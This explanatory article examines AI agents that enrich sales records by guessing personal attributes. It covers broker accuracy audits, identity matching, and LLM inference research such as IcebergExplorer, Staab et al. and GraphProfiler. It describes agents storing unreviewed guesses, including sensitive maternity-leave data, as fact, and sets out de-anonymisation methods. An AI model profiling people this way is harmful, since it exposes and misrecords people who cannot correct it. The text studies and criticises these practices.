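# Personal attributes guessed by AI agents and stored as fact

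## Records, enrichment and the people described in them

Data enrichment is the practice of supplementing an organisation's file on a person with information the person did not supply. Companies did this well before language models existed, mostly for marketing, by buying the missing details from other companies. Software vendors now sell AI agents that do it. These programs run on a large language model (a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it), search the web and other sources, decide what to add, and write it into the file with little or no human review. Their additions include both details they found in a source and guesses.

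### Thin records and why companies fill them

A record is an organisation's entry about one person. It consists of fields, such as "job title", that each hold one value. A company keeps its records of customers and leads (possible customers) in software called a customer database, or CRM (short for "customer relationship management"). Salesforce and HubSpot are two common CRMs.

Most records start with little information. Superteams, a vendor of enrichment agents, describes typical ones: "A phone number without a company name. A Gmail address with no role." They come from web forms, trade events, call-centre logs and partners' referrals. In an invented example, a company that sells payroll software has only Helen Marsh's name and work email address, taken from a trade fair's visitor list. A salesperson who opens her record cannot tell whether she chooses payroll software for her employer.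 A search for heads of payroll at firms with more than 200 staff will also leave her out, because the fields for job title and company size are empty.

Companies have a real commercial reason to fill blanks in their records. According to *Benefits of Data Enrichment*, a page from Coffee, which sells a CRM agent, sales representatives spend about 25% of their time on data entry, and the agent saves each of them 8 to 12 hours a week. A quarter of a 40-hour week is ten hours, so Coffee is effectively claiming to eliminate all of that work, which deserves some doubt. The page also says that business contact details go out of date at a rate of 2.1% a month, or 22.5% a year, and that 73% of business buyers avoid suppliers that send them irrelevant messages. These are a vendor's figures, some of them second-hand, and should be treated as approximate. The general direction is still believable, because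 someone who runs a payroll department is better off with one message about payroll software than with ten about forklift trucks.

Regulators, who have no commercial interest in the data, have made similar points. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gave an example in *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017) of an insurance application that asks fewer questions because the insurer can get the answers elsewhere. The US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2014), criticised the data trade for its secrecy but granted that the trade helps people find products they like.

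Much of what agents fill in is mundane. Lyzr's vendor page *Deploy AI Agents for Automated Lead Enrichment* lists job title, company size, industry, the technology a company uses, "intent scores", LinkedIn addresses and whether an email address works. Most of these describe an employer, or a working role that its holder has probably made public, but an intent score is a prediction of what somebody will do. Lyzr also lets customers configure their own fields.

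### Four ways a value can originate

In 2014 Martin Abrams of the Information Accountability Foundation proposed classifying personal data by how they originate, and regulators have used his scheme since. People *give* some data knowingly, for instance on a form. Devices and programs record *observed* data automatically, through website cookies, sensors or cameras. *Calculated* data (Abrams's word is "derived") come from a simple operation on other data, such as dividing a customer's total spending by her number of visits. *Inferred* data come from a more complex analysis that finds correlations and uses them to categorize people; the ICO's examples are credit scores and predictions of future health. The ICO notes that inferred data are less certain than calculated data because they are based on probabilities.

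In a table adapted from Abrams, OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* rates the individual's awareness as high for all data given, medium or low for data observed, medium to low for data calculated, and low for all data inferred. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, adds a category for data acquired from a third party such as a broker. This category describes how data was obtained more than how it originated, since a purchased file can hold all four kinds.

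There is no clear distinction between calculating and inferring. The ICO counts a credit score as inferred, while the OECD merges the two categories and gives credit scores as an example of "derived" data. A workable test is to treat a value as calculated if it has to be true whenever the inputs are true. Average spending per visit meets this test, but "likely to default" is inferred, however good the arithmetic, because it could be false even if the inputs are true. An inferred attribute is therefore a statement about a person that appears in no source and that a human or a program concluded from other information.

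Any of the four origins can fill the same field. Marsh's record could acquire the following values in these ways:

| Field | Given | Observed | Calculated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | She types it into a form | A call recorder captures her introducing herself | A lookup table turns "Hd Payroll UK" into the standard "Head of Payroll" | A program concludes it from the questions she asks |
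| Age band | She enters her date of birth | A scanner at a venue door reads her identity card | Software subtracts her date of birth from today's date | A program estimates it from the year she left university |
| Health | She tells an insurer about a condition | A wristband records her heartbeat | An app averages a month of heartbeats | A program concludes from her purchases that she is pregnant |
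| Buying intention | She ticks "we plan to buy within three months" | A website logs her request for a price | Software counts her visits to the pricing page | A model scores her as likely to buy |

The age band "35–44" looks the same in all four cases.

Buying intention fits the scheme worst, because a website can record only what people do, not what they intend. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, classes "intent" as inferred data and lists the signals behind it, including site searches, downloads and purchases. Concluding from a download log that someone wants to buy is a guess, but a field named "intent" doesn't show that.

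European law already treats personal data differently depending on where it came from. People have a right to take their data from one service to another. Under the *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016) from the Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's data protection authorities, this right covers data a person typed in or a device recorded, such as a heartbeat or a search history. It does not cover health assessments or credit scores that a company worked out from that data, because the company created them. The person can still ask to see such conclusions under a separate right of access, but she has to know that the company holds a record on her.

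### From the broker's file to the agent

The older way to fill a blank in a record was to look the person up, often through a data broker, a business that collects and sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. According to a description carried by LexBlog, a client sent the broker a person's name and email address and got back a home address and telephone number. The trade was already large when the FTC ordered nine brokers to provide information about their business in December 2012. One of the nine held 700 billion data elements, and another was adding more than 3 billion a month.

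None of the nine collected anything from the people themselves, according to the full report, the FTC's *Data Brokers*. They took their material from government registers, from public sources such as directories and social media, and from commercial sellers, often other brokers. (How often such files are wrong is a separate matter.)

These files already contained guesses before language models were involved, because brokers routinely drew conclusions about people as part of the product. They inferred an interest in boating from a boating licence, and loyalty to Ford from two Ford purchases. They also predicted purchases. In the FTC's description, a broker took the people who had bought camping gear in the past year, identified the characteristics they shared, searched its database for others with the same characteristics, and sold the result as a list of consumers interested in buying camping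 gear. Other lists and categories concerned pregnancy, diabetes and high cholesterol.

The FTC called the raw details "actual" data elements and the conclusions "derived" ones, and found that brokers sold both together. Its example is an entry for a Jane Doe that lists her name, age (36), marital status, interests (children and recreational sports) and street address. A buyer cannot tell from the entry whether Doe ever said she liked sports.

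The older system was limited to categories that somebody had decided in advance were worth compiling. One firm that supplied the brokers sorted over 240 million consumers into 1,000 interest categories, but if a client wanted to know something that no broker had thought to collect, the field stayed blank.

Agents let customers request attributes beyond a data provider's fixed list. In teaching customers to use its agent, Claygent, the sales-software company Clay says that older providers return "static database results", while Claygent browses websites and reads pages to find what the databases lack. In *Specialized agents for every part of your GTM* ("go-to-market", meaning sales and marketing), Clay says users can ask for the best contact at a company or have the agent rank a lead from 1 to 10, and it promises data that "no provider has".

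The first step on lemlist's vendor page *Outreach that feels truly researched. Handled by AI agents* is headed "Create a field that thinks for you". The user adds an empty column to a table of leads, picks the kinds of source the agent may use (web pages, LinkedIn profiles, recordings of past calls, the company's own CRM), and describes in ordinary words what she wants to know and in what format. The agent then fills in the column for every lead. A user can add "family situation" this way by writing one sentence, whereas a broker needed a business plan to add it to its files.

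Some vendors advertise the guessing openly. Superteams says that its agent infers a lead's "probable role", decides whether the person is a buyer, an evaluator or merely a researcher, and can decode intent from a message as short as "Need a demo". It also suggests using the agent in healthcare to detect urgency in patients' messages. This might well get someone to a doctor sooner, but it is also a guess about the person's health. Coffee's agent uses a tracking pixel (a tiny invisible image that reports who loads a web page) to identify the company that an anonymous visitor belongs to. It then infers named individuals, with title and email address, so the existence of the record is itself the result of an inference.

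Agents can also write to the client's records, whereas a broker returned a file and the client chose what to do with it. Lyzr describes agents that start on their own when a new lead appears, fetch data from several sources, check it, and update the record directly in the CRM. They then keep monitoring the person and update the record when something changes. Lyzr promises consent checks along the way, and Superteams promises full audit logs. These sources are all sales pages, so they are good evidence of what the vendors offer but not of how well any of it works.

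### Who takes part, and who does not

The payroll-software company in Marsh's case is the deploying organisation, meaning the company or public body that runs the agent and keeps the record. It probably rents the agent from a vendor such as Clay, which in turn relies on a model developer, the company that trained the underlying language model. *Clay*, a customer story from the model developer OpenAI, presents Claygent as a product that Clay made by integrating GPT-4. Data brokers still play a part, since agents query their files as one source among many.

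The layers can also overlap. Anthropic, another model developer, lists enrichment products that run inside its assistant Claude, so a salesperson can enrich a record without leaving the chat window. One listing, Anthropic's *Clay*, includes a tool named "add-contact-data-points", and another, Anthropic's *Vibe Prospecting*, advertises coverage of more than 800 million contacts. The *Clay* listing advises users to connect only to developers they trust, but the people described in the records don't get to make that choice.

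Those contacts are the profiled people, meaning the people the records describe. Marsh is one of them. She does not use the agent or have an account with the vendor, and she may never have heard of the company that holds her record. When the agent guesses wrong about her, she is not there to correct it. The salesperson using the agent cannot spot the error either, having turned to it because he knows less about Marsh than she does. By contrast, if a chatbot guesses that its user is a student when she is a surgeon, she will see the mistake and can correct it in her next message.

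Suppose that the payroll company now runs its agent on her. The instruction asks for her role, her age band, anything that might help to open a conversation, and an estimate of when she will buy. The third item is ordinary sales practice: lemlist suggests using its agents to find common ground for "icebreakers". A minute later the record looks like this:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh |
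| Work email | her address at her employer | her address at her employer |
| Job title | (blank) | Head of Payroll |
| Age band | (blank) | 35–44 |
| Personal context | (blank) | recently on maternity leave |
| Buying intention | (blank) | likely to buy this quarter |

Marsh told the company none of the four new things. Her job title may well be on a web page, and she would probably not mind a payroll vendor knowing it. The maternity leave is more sensitive, and European law may protect it more strictly than the rest. Nobody asked for it specifically. The agent found or inferred something that fit a request for conversation openers, and saved the entry before anyone at the company had read it.

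## Where the material comes from, and whether it is about the right person

An agent can store false values in Helen Marsh's record without making a bad guess, because the file or web page it relies on may be wrong, years old, or about a different Helen Marsh. How often this happens depends a good deal on what the agent reads.

### What an agent reads

The brokers' files that agents query draw on voter, court and criminal records, vehicle registrations and loyalty cards, according to Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues in *Auditing a data broker's advertising interface*. Buying from such a file can be simple. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) describe a self-service website that Experian, a credit-reporting company and data broker, ran until April 2021. Customers uploaded a spreadsheet of names and addresses and chose the attributes they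 wanted, from age and sex to net worth or a segment such as "new parents". Experian returned the spreadsheet with those columns filled in. Prices ranged from under a cent to more than 20 cents a record, depending on the attribute. Business attributes are also for sale. Eyeota's *B2B Audiences* (2026), a guide for advertisers, offers groups of people selected by job title, seniority and size of employer.

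Agents add the open web to this. Marsh's employer may have a staff page, and Marsh may have a LinkedIn profile that she wrote herself and may not have updated since she last looked for a job. Other people publish much of the rest. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to universities, employers and community groups, which put names, photos and awards online to promote themselves. When Chen and colleagues ran a profiling agent on volunteers and showed them the results, 75% found information that somebody had published without their consent. Of the 49 images the agent collected, seven still had hidden data attached, such as the photographer's name, the camera model or the location.

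Brokers also track website visits. A cookie is a small file that a website leaves in a browser so that the site, or a company working with it, can recognise the browser later. Brokers collect cookies across many sites and infer attributes from the browsing history. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, give the example of a broker that concludes that a user is female from visits to make-up sites, or old from visits to retirement sites. But a cookie identifies a browser, which a whole family may share.

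### How often bought data is wrong

Kaplan and colleagues tested Experian's website in a way that closely resembles enrichment. Their test covered 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina, with equal numbers of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people and the same spread of ages in each group. The state publishes voters' names, addresses and ages, so the researchers could upload the names and addresses, buy each person's age from Experian, and compare it with the official one. The purchase cost about $518, or 1.5 cents a person.

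Experian supplied the right age, within a year, for 64% of the white voters, 59% of the Black voters, 55% of the Asian voters and 51% of the Hispanic voters. It found no firm match for another 18% to 27%, depending on the group. For the remaining 17% to 23%, it reported a match to the individual person but gave the wrong age. These errors are the most troubling for anyone who keeps records, because a customer can see that a field is blank but not that an age is wrong. Among the voters Experian matched, about one in five white voters and nearly one in three Hispanic voters got a wrong age.

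Age should be one of the easier attributes to get right, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and in this state anybody can look it up. An attribute such as "interested in new payroll software" has neither advantage.

The results were worse for the young and for people in poor areas. Experian had the correct age for 32% of Hispanic voters under 26, against 65% of those over 54. It was correct for 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest areas and 67% of white voters in the least poor ones. The ethnic gaps remained after Kaplan and colleagues accounted for age, gender and local poverty. However, they tested only one service from one broker, and it was not the one lenders and landlords use.

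Other attributes are no more accurate. Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook’s Advertising Platform*, used targeted Facebook ads to find out what brokers' files held about 183 American volunteers. At least 40% of the attributes were "not at all accurate", and financial attributes could be badly wrong too. Kaplan and colleagues point out that these errors also appeared in the files of people whose other attributes were correct. This suggests that the broker often had wrong information about the right person. They also caution that the volunteers, who had to install a browser plugin, may not be typical.

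Advertisers buy age more often than any other attribute, followed by gender. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, a set of slides by Neumann and Tucker, quotes survey figures of 76% and 61%. In a 2019 audit, Neumann and colleagues checked the ages, genders and some of the interests that brokers had assigned to people through cookies. They matched the cookies to members of a survey panel who had stated these attributes themselves, then counted, for example, how many people in a broker's "male" segment were men. The table gives the brokers' average accuracy and the accuracy of choosing internet users at random.

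| Segment | Brokers' average accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

Overall, the 14 brokers were less accurate than a coin toss at identifying gender. The best was right 62.7% of the time and the worst 25.7%. Shared devices explain some of the error, since accuracy was 37.2% in households with children and 51.4%, still close to chance, in households without them.

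Some rows need caveats. The 50% for gender comes from the general population, and if the panel had more women than men, a random choice from the panel would also have scored below 50%. For most brokers, the researchers could test only men aged 25–44 instead of 25–54. A random choice would fall in that narrower group less than 26.5% of the time, so the comparison may be unfair to the brokers. The high scores for sports are less impressive than they look because anyone who plays, follows or attends any sport, or wants to read about it, counted as interested.

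The same audit includes a better result. In early 2016, six advertising platforms each tried to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54, choosing the websites and data themselves. On average, 59% of the ads reached that group, more than twice the 26.5% expected by chance. That may satisfy an advertiser, since showing an ad to the wrong person costs very little. But 59% is a poor standard for a field in a sales record, which is a claim about one person.

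The payroll company wants to know whether Marsh has a say in what her employer buys, which is more specific than her gender. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023) studied nearly the same question about IT decision-makers in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*. From September 2019 to April 2020, they worked with a large IT brand on an advertising campaign in the United States. They bought ready-made segments of IT decision-makers from five leading brokers and asked the people the ads reached what their responsibilities at work were. None of the segments did better than showing the ads at random.

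Three of the five brokers had inferred who the decision-makers were from signals such as page views and location. The other two sold lists of about 24 million identified people, with names, roles, locations and contact details. The lists did only marginally better than the inferred segments. When the researchers checked them against other online sources, essential details such as job function or location were wrong for most of the people listed. That is worrying for enrichment, because a list of names and roles looks like a list of facts. The researchers also found signs that some profiles had been attached to the wrong cookie when listed people were matched to browsers. Information that websites had collected from their own visitors worked better than anything the brokers sold.

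*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), the journal article that followed the slides, examines which people these errors affect most. Across five field tests and 15 brokers, people with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have an accurate one. The article links this to spending more time online and owning more devices, which give brokers more data to work with. The choice of broker explained differences in who had a profile, but virtually none of the differences in accuracy.

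These audits are a few years old, and brokers may have improved since, though Neumann told The Record, a news site, that audiences built on brokers' cookies are often inaccurate and that this "has not changed".

### Asking one supplier after another

Enrichment software often handles gaps in one supplier's data by querying several suppliers in turn, which vendors call a "waterfall". It queries supplier A for Marsh's job title, then B if A returns nothing, then C, and stops at the first answer. This saves money because the company doesn't have to buy the same title three times, but the search stops even if the answer is wrong.

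Suppose a company has 1,000 records without a job title (the numbers are invented). Supplier A returns titles for 500 people, and 450 of them are correct. Supplier B returns titles for 300 of the remaining 500, and 225 are correct. Supplier C returns titles for 160 of the last 200, and half are correct. The company has now filled 96% of the blanks, but 205 of the 960 new titles are wrong. Dropping C would remove 80 of those errors, although the company's dashboard would look worse because the share of blanks filled would fall to 80%.

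Accuracy declines along the chain in this example because A has already handled the people who are easy to find. The results in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* make this plausible for real suppliers. If brokers differ mainly in whom they cover, a second and third broker will fill more fields without being any more accurate. The people left for them will also tend to be those about whom little data exists.

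The arrangement also gives suppliers a bad incentive. The search ends when a supplier returns an answer, so one that is unsure has a reason to guess rather than return nothing and send the customer to a competitor. Nobody then finds out whether the next supplier would have given a different answer. Comparing answers from all three would catch some errors, but the FTC found that brokers often buy from each other, so two suppliers that agree may be repeating the same mistake.

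Sales material tends to emphasise how many people a supplier can find. Experian's *Activate B2B audiences across every screen*, for instance, promises "higher match rates" from combining the company's identity data with Dun & Bradstreet's business contacts. The data about a matched person can still be wrong. In the North Carolina audit, Experian matched 78% of the Asian voters and had the right age for 55%.

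### Two people called Helen Marsh

Before an agent can use a web page, it has to decide whether the page is about the right person. Suppose an agent is looking up Helen Marsh and finds two pages with that name. One is a staff page at the company named in her email address. The other is a newsletter from a parents' group in Leeds, where she works. In it, the group thanks a Helen Marsh for running a cake stall during her maternity leave.

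In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the classic method for deciding whether two records describe the same person. For each detail on which the records agree, the method takes the probability of agreement if they describe the same person and divides it by the probability of agreement if they describe two different people. The result is called a *likelihood ratio*. Agreement on a rare detail produces a high ratio because two strangers seldom share it.

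The figures below are invented. They assume a country with 40 million adults, of whom one in 200,000 is called Helen Marsh, one in 80 lives in Leeds, and one in 100,000 works for Marsh's employer, a firm of 400 people.

| Detail that agrees | Chance if same person | Chance if different people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name: Helen Marsh | 95% | 1 in 200,000 | 190,000 |
| City: Leeds | 90% | 1 in 80 | 72 |
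| Employer | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 |

The chances in the second column are below 100% because people marry, move and change jobs, and because web pages contain mistakes.

Without any of these details, the odds that a page about some adult is about this particular one are 1 to 40 million. The method multiplies those odds by the ratio for each detail that agrees:

odds that it is the same person = starting odds × ratio for the first detail × ratio for the second detail, and so on

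The staff page matches Marsh's name and employer. Multiplying 1/40,000,000 by 190,000 and by 70,000 gives odds of about 330 to 1, or a 99.7% probability that the page is about her. The newsletter matches her name and city, which gives odds of about 1 to 3, or a probability of roughly 25%. The probability is low because the country has about 200 women called Helen Marsh, and two or three of them probably live in Leeds. If the agent accepts the newsletter anyway, there is about a 75% chance that it has attributed another woman's maternity leave to Marsh.

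Common names make it harder to tell whether a source is about the right person. If the prospect were called Sarah Jones, and one adult in 5,000 had that name, the odds that even the staff page was about her would be only about 8 to 1, because a firm with 400 employees could have a second Sarah Jones.

The multiplication works only if the details are independent. Most people at a Leeds office live in or near Leeds, so once a page matches on employer, a match on city adds almost no evidence. A program that multiplies by 72 anyway will greatly overstate the odds that the page is about the right person. A mismatch lowers the odds, but often by less than one would expect. If a page gives a different employer, the odds fall only to about a third of what they were, because people change jobs.

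Fellegi and Sunter's method links two records that score above an upper threshold, keeps them apart if they score below a lower one, and sends the doubtful cases in between to a person for review. An enrichment agent that works without a reviewer can only leave the field blank or guess whether the newsletter is about the right person.

An agent can also identify someone who never gave a name by combining clues that would not be enough individually. Chen and colleagues describe how this might work for an anonymous social media user. She posts a screenshot of an email accepting her first paper at a security conference, with the identifying details covered. In another post she recommends places to eat near her campus, and the platform shows which city she is posting from. If that city has only one university, and the conference's public list of accepted papers includes only one first author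 from there, the agent can work out her name.

A record can be matched to the right person and still be wrong because the page is old. The staff page might call Marsh head of payroll three years after she moved to another department. Coffee, a vendor, says 22.5% of business contact details go out of date each year. If that figure is reliable, fewer than half would still be correct after three years. Taking the page down may not help, since web archives and mirror sites often keep earlier versions, as Chen and colleagues note. The likelihood ratio can't catch this kind of error, because the page really is about her.

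### An agent that does its own research

Chen and colleagues built an agent, IcebergExplorer, to see how much a stranger could learn about somebody from public sources. It starts with little more than a name and works in rounds:

1. A language model writes search queries, based on the starting information and whatever the agent has found so far.
2. A search tool returns a list of results. The model scores the short preview of each one for relevance, novelty and likely value, and the program drops those with a low total.
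3. The program downloads the remaining pages, and the model extracts the passages, images and links that concern the person.
4. The model rates how confident it is that the material is about the right person. Anything below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 goes no further.
5. The model compares what is left with the profile so far. It then adds a new fact, updates an old one, or deletes one that the new evidence contradicts.

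At the end of each round, the model looks for gaps in the profile and for conclusions that no single page states (the next section covers these guesses). The agent then starts again, for up to five rounds.

Step 4 is identity matching, but the number is the model's own judgement and isn't based on a count of people with the same name. If 0.6 were a true probability, the agent would be accepting some pages with a 40% chance of being about somebody else. One such page can cause many more errors, because the agent uses new facts in the next round's searches. If the agent adds the cake stall to Marsh's profile, it may then search for the parents' group. IcebergExplorer limits this drift by rechecking everything against the starting information in every round.

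In the main test, the agent profiled 30 computer scientists, chosen at random from the first authors at a recent conference, who had all agreed to take part. It received only their full names and main affiliations. Two people checked every fact by hand. For comparison, three doctoral students in computer science did the same profiling task. Chen and colleagues call them "human experts". The numbers of false facts in the table are calculated from the other columns.

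| Who did the research | Facts per person | Correct | False facts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.93 | 93.05% | 6.7 | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70.32 | 92.44% | 5.3 | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.70 | 79.21% | 20.9 | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.40 | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |

Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about six times as much as the humans did. It cost less than $3 a person, or roughly three cents a fact, which is twice what Experian charged for an age. Of the statements it produced, 93% were true, which would be good enough for many purposes, but the average profile still contained six or seven false statements alongside about 89 true ones. A company that ran the agent on 10,000 sales leads would pay up to $30,000 and store nearly 67,000 false statements.

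Every web address that the Gemini version collected was a working page about the right person, so its mistakes must have come from misreading the pages or drawing wrong conclusions from them. It did worst on basic facts about name, ethnicity, sex and age, of which only 58.74% were correct, compared with 96.75% of those about career history. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, got 90.26% of the basic facts right but only 50.27% of those about careers. Whether an agent can be trusted with a job title therefore depends heavily on which model the vendor uses.

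Academics are unusually easy subjects because their publications, posts and affiliations are well organized online, often on official pages. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason. They also ran the GPT-4.1 version on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the results themselves. The agent found about 68 facts per person, of which 92.33% were correct. Surprisingly, this is much better than the same model's results for the computer scientists. The difference may be due to who did the checking, since the volunteers could have been more lenient than trained annotators, or better informed about their own lives.

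The web addresses were less accurate. Only 70.43% were correct for the volunteers, compared with more than 99% for the computer scientists with the same model. The other 30% will include dead links as well as pages about other people, and Chen and colleagues don't say how many of each. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if ordinary people are harder to tell apart than published researchers. Both groups were small, and nobody has shown that the results would hold for a list of sales leads.

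Language models with ordinary web search did not match the full procedure. When Chen and colleagues gave the same task to Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and reasoning, it produced about 17 facts per person, of which 3.75% were correct. Meta AI's research mode scored 0.74%. GPT-4o with search and reasoning scored 92.39% but found only about nine facts. Models without web access got almost nothing right, so the accurate profiles came from web pages rather than training data. The Gemini version tested dates from March 2025. Newer models may well find more and make fewer mistakes, but they will still draw on the same staff pages and brokers' files.

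## How a model guesses what no page says

A page can be about the right person and still lack the detail that the payroll company wants. Suppose Helen Marsh's LinkedIn profile shows that she left university in 2008 but doesn't give her age. A model can still guess her age band. Most British students finish at 21 or 22, so she is probably about 40 now, and the agent writes "35–44". The guess is sensible, but a woman who graduated in 2008 at 35 and is now 53 would get the same one.

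### From a cue to an attribute

Much of the research on such guesses goes back to a prompt (the text a program sends to a model) from Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*. They wanted to know how much a model could work out about people who post on Reddit, a discussion site where most users go by pseudonyms. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program pastes one person's comments into the prompt and asks the model to guess the author's age, sex, occupation and so on.
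2. The model goes through the text and writes out its reasoning about each attribute.
3. It lists its three best guesses for each attribute, likeliest first.
4. The program extracts the guesses from the answer.

An enrichment agent can work in much the same way, except that it saves the first guess to a record.

Staab and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with invented posts modelled on real ones. In one, the writer's only memory from first grade is watching the 1969 moon landing. Children start first grade at about six, so the writer was born around 1963. In another, a Swiss student had to do "RS" before university. RS, the army's recruit school, is compulsory only for men, so the student is male. A third writer complains about busybodies in hawker centres and ends sentences with "la" and "leh", which points to Singapore. The model learned which words, places and life events tend to occur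 together from its training text, not from rules that someone programmed.

These cues almost settle the question, but most cues only shift the odds. The likelihood ratio from the previous section applies here too, and the starting odds are the odds of the attribute in the population.

Suppose that 20% of a company's leads have school-age children, and that parents are five times as likely as other people to mention half-term in an email (both numbers are invented). The odds that a lead is a parent start at 1 to 4, and a mention of half-term raises them to 5 to 4, a probability of 56%. "Parent" is then the best guess, but it is wrong for 44% of the leads who mention half-term. They may be teachers, grandparents or people who avoid trains that week. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but a good guess has to reflect both the cue and the population.

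When the cues are weak, a model's guess mostly reflects the population. In an appendix, Staab and colleagues describe giving OpenAI's GPT-4 rows of American census data on 1,000 people in New York who were born abroad. The rows contained nothing these people had written. To guess someone's sex, for example, the model had only the person's area, income, age, occupation, birthplace and weekly working hours. On all five attributes tested, GPT-4 did better than always giving the most common answer. On sex, income and place of birth, it came close to a program trained on about 100,000 such rows. GPT-4 can therefore predict well from population averages, but if a man and a woman have identical rows, it can't tell them apart and will guess the wrong sex for one of them.

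People find it hard to tell what a model can infer from a text. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts that each let a model infer one attribute, and asked them which attributes a model could infer. Participants did only a little better than chance. They then learned which attribute it was and tried to rewrite the text to hide it, which worked 28% of the time.

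### Tests on real and invented Reddit users

For their main test, Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. They had no record of the writers' true ages or jobs, so two of them read the comments and noted their own conclusions, which took 112 hours. GPT-4's first guess matched theirs for 85.5% of the 1,066 attributes they were reasonably sure about. It took less than half an hour and cost about $20. After software masked place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly 55% of the time, down from 86%, so it was often working from indirect cues.

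This was a striking result in 2023, because older programs needed training data for each attribute. But the test measures how often the model agrees with two readers. If a woman writes the way both the readers and the model expect a man to write, they will all guess wrong and the test will count the model's guess as correct.

The comments were too personal to publish, so Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) created a public benchmark (a standard test) called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 invented 300 people, each with an age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. Language models playing those people then wrote 7,823 comments on a simulated forum. The true answers are known because the attributes came before the comments. GPT-4 guessed 76% correctly.

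*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) describes a more recent system intended to make the guesses traceable. From each post separately, the system uses a model to extract things such as jobs, places and money worries, and the relationships between them. It stores these as a network in which every item links back to its post. To guess somebody's income, it retrieves the relevant part of the network and asks GPT-4o for an answer and the items that support it.

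GraphProfiler correctly guessed 86.7% of 700 attributes from SynthPAI. The 2023 prompt scored 88.7% with the same model, so GraphProfiler's added complexity made its guesses easier to trace but no more accurate. The second test used PANDORA, a collection of comment histories from real Reddit users who had given their age and sex in labels beside their usernames. The test covered 208 people with an average of 450 comments each, and Khan and colleagues removed comments that stated age or sex. GraphProfiler scored 80.8% on age and 88.5% on sex, or 84.6% overall. The 2023 prompt was again more accurate on the histories it could process, but seven were too long for it.

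The links also let researchers check whether a correct guess came from the person's own posts. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the cited posts supported the correct guesses. It found support in 88.3% of the SynthPAI cases but only 69.4% of the PANDORA cases, which involve real people. Some of the other correct PANDORA guesses were probably lucky or based on averages, although GPT-4o may also have been too strict. Human annotators who looked at a sample accepted more of the evidence than it did.

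In another test, the researchers took 30 PANDORA users whose attributes GraphProfiler had guessed correctly, deleted the posts it had cited, and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time. Other posts may have contained similar cues, and a blind guess at sex is right about half the time.

GraphProfiler used an invented SynthPAI user's posts about budgeting and part-time work to infer a low income. Without those posts, it changed its answer to "medium". It could have left the income blank, which would have been more honest.

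### Guessing from the adverts people see

Facebook chooses adverts partly using what its system has learned about a user, so the adverts contain information about that person. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested how much information they contain, using 435,314 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. A browser plugin collected the adverts between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire, which supplied the correct answers.

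Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each advert. It then guessed the user's attributes from one browsing session at a time and combined its notes on all the sessions. The table compares its final accuracy with that of two methods that guess from national statistics without using the adverts.

| Attribute | Model | Always the commonest answer nationally | Random draw from national figures |
|---|---|---|---|
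| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% | 49.9% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Employment | 62.0% | 56.7% | 46.9% |
| Education | 44.9% | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Party preference | 39.9% | 3.1% | 19.9% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.1% | 9.3% | 8.3% |

The adverts clearly helped the model guess age, where it was off by less than one bracket on average. They helped only a little with employment. They did not help it pick the exact income bracket, though its wrong answers on income were somewhat closer to the truth than those of the two blind methods.

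The gain for gender is smaller than it looks because the volunteers were not typical Australians. The sex that is more common nationally made up only 36.5% of them. Always guessing the other sex would have been right 63.5% of the time, and the model beat that by about 11 percentage points.

The model guessed some attributes better when it had more material. From a single session, it scored 59% on gender and 20% on age, and it had about 72 sessions per user to combine. Better models also helped. On a sample of 100 sessions, GPT-5 identified gender 76% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74% for human annotators. But even a newer model can't do much without a cue to use. On income, all six models tested scored between 6% and 14%, where a blind guess would score about 8%.

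### Job title and seniority

Models have become good at guessing broad occupations from long histories of comments. In the 2023 Reddit test, GPT-4 scored 71.6%. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) then introduced AutoProfiler, in which several agents divide the work of reading a user's posts in batches of ten, extracting attributes and resolving contradictions with earlier findings. AutoProfiler raised GPT-4's score for occupation on SynthPAI from 73.9% to 95.4%, and GPT-5 reached 97.5%.

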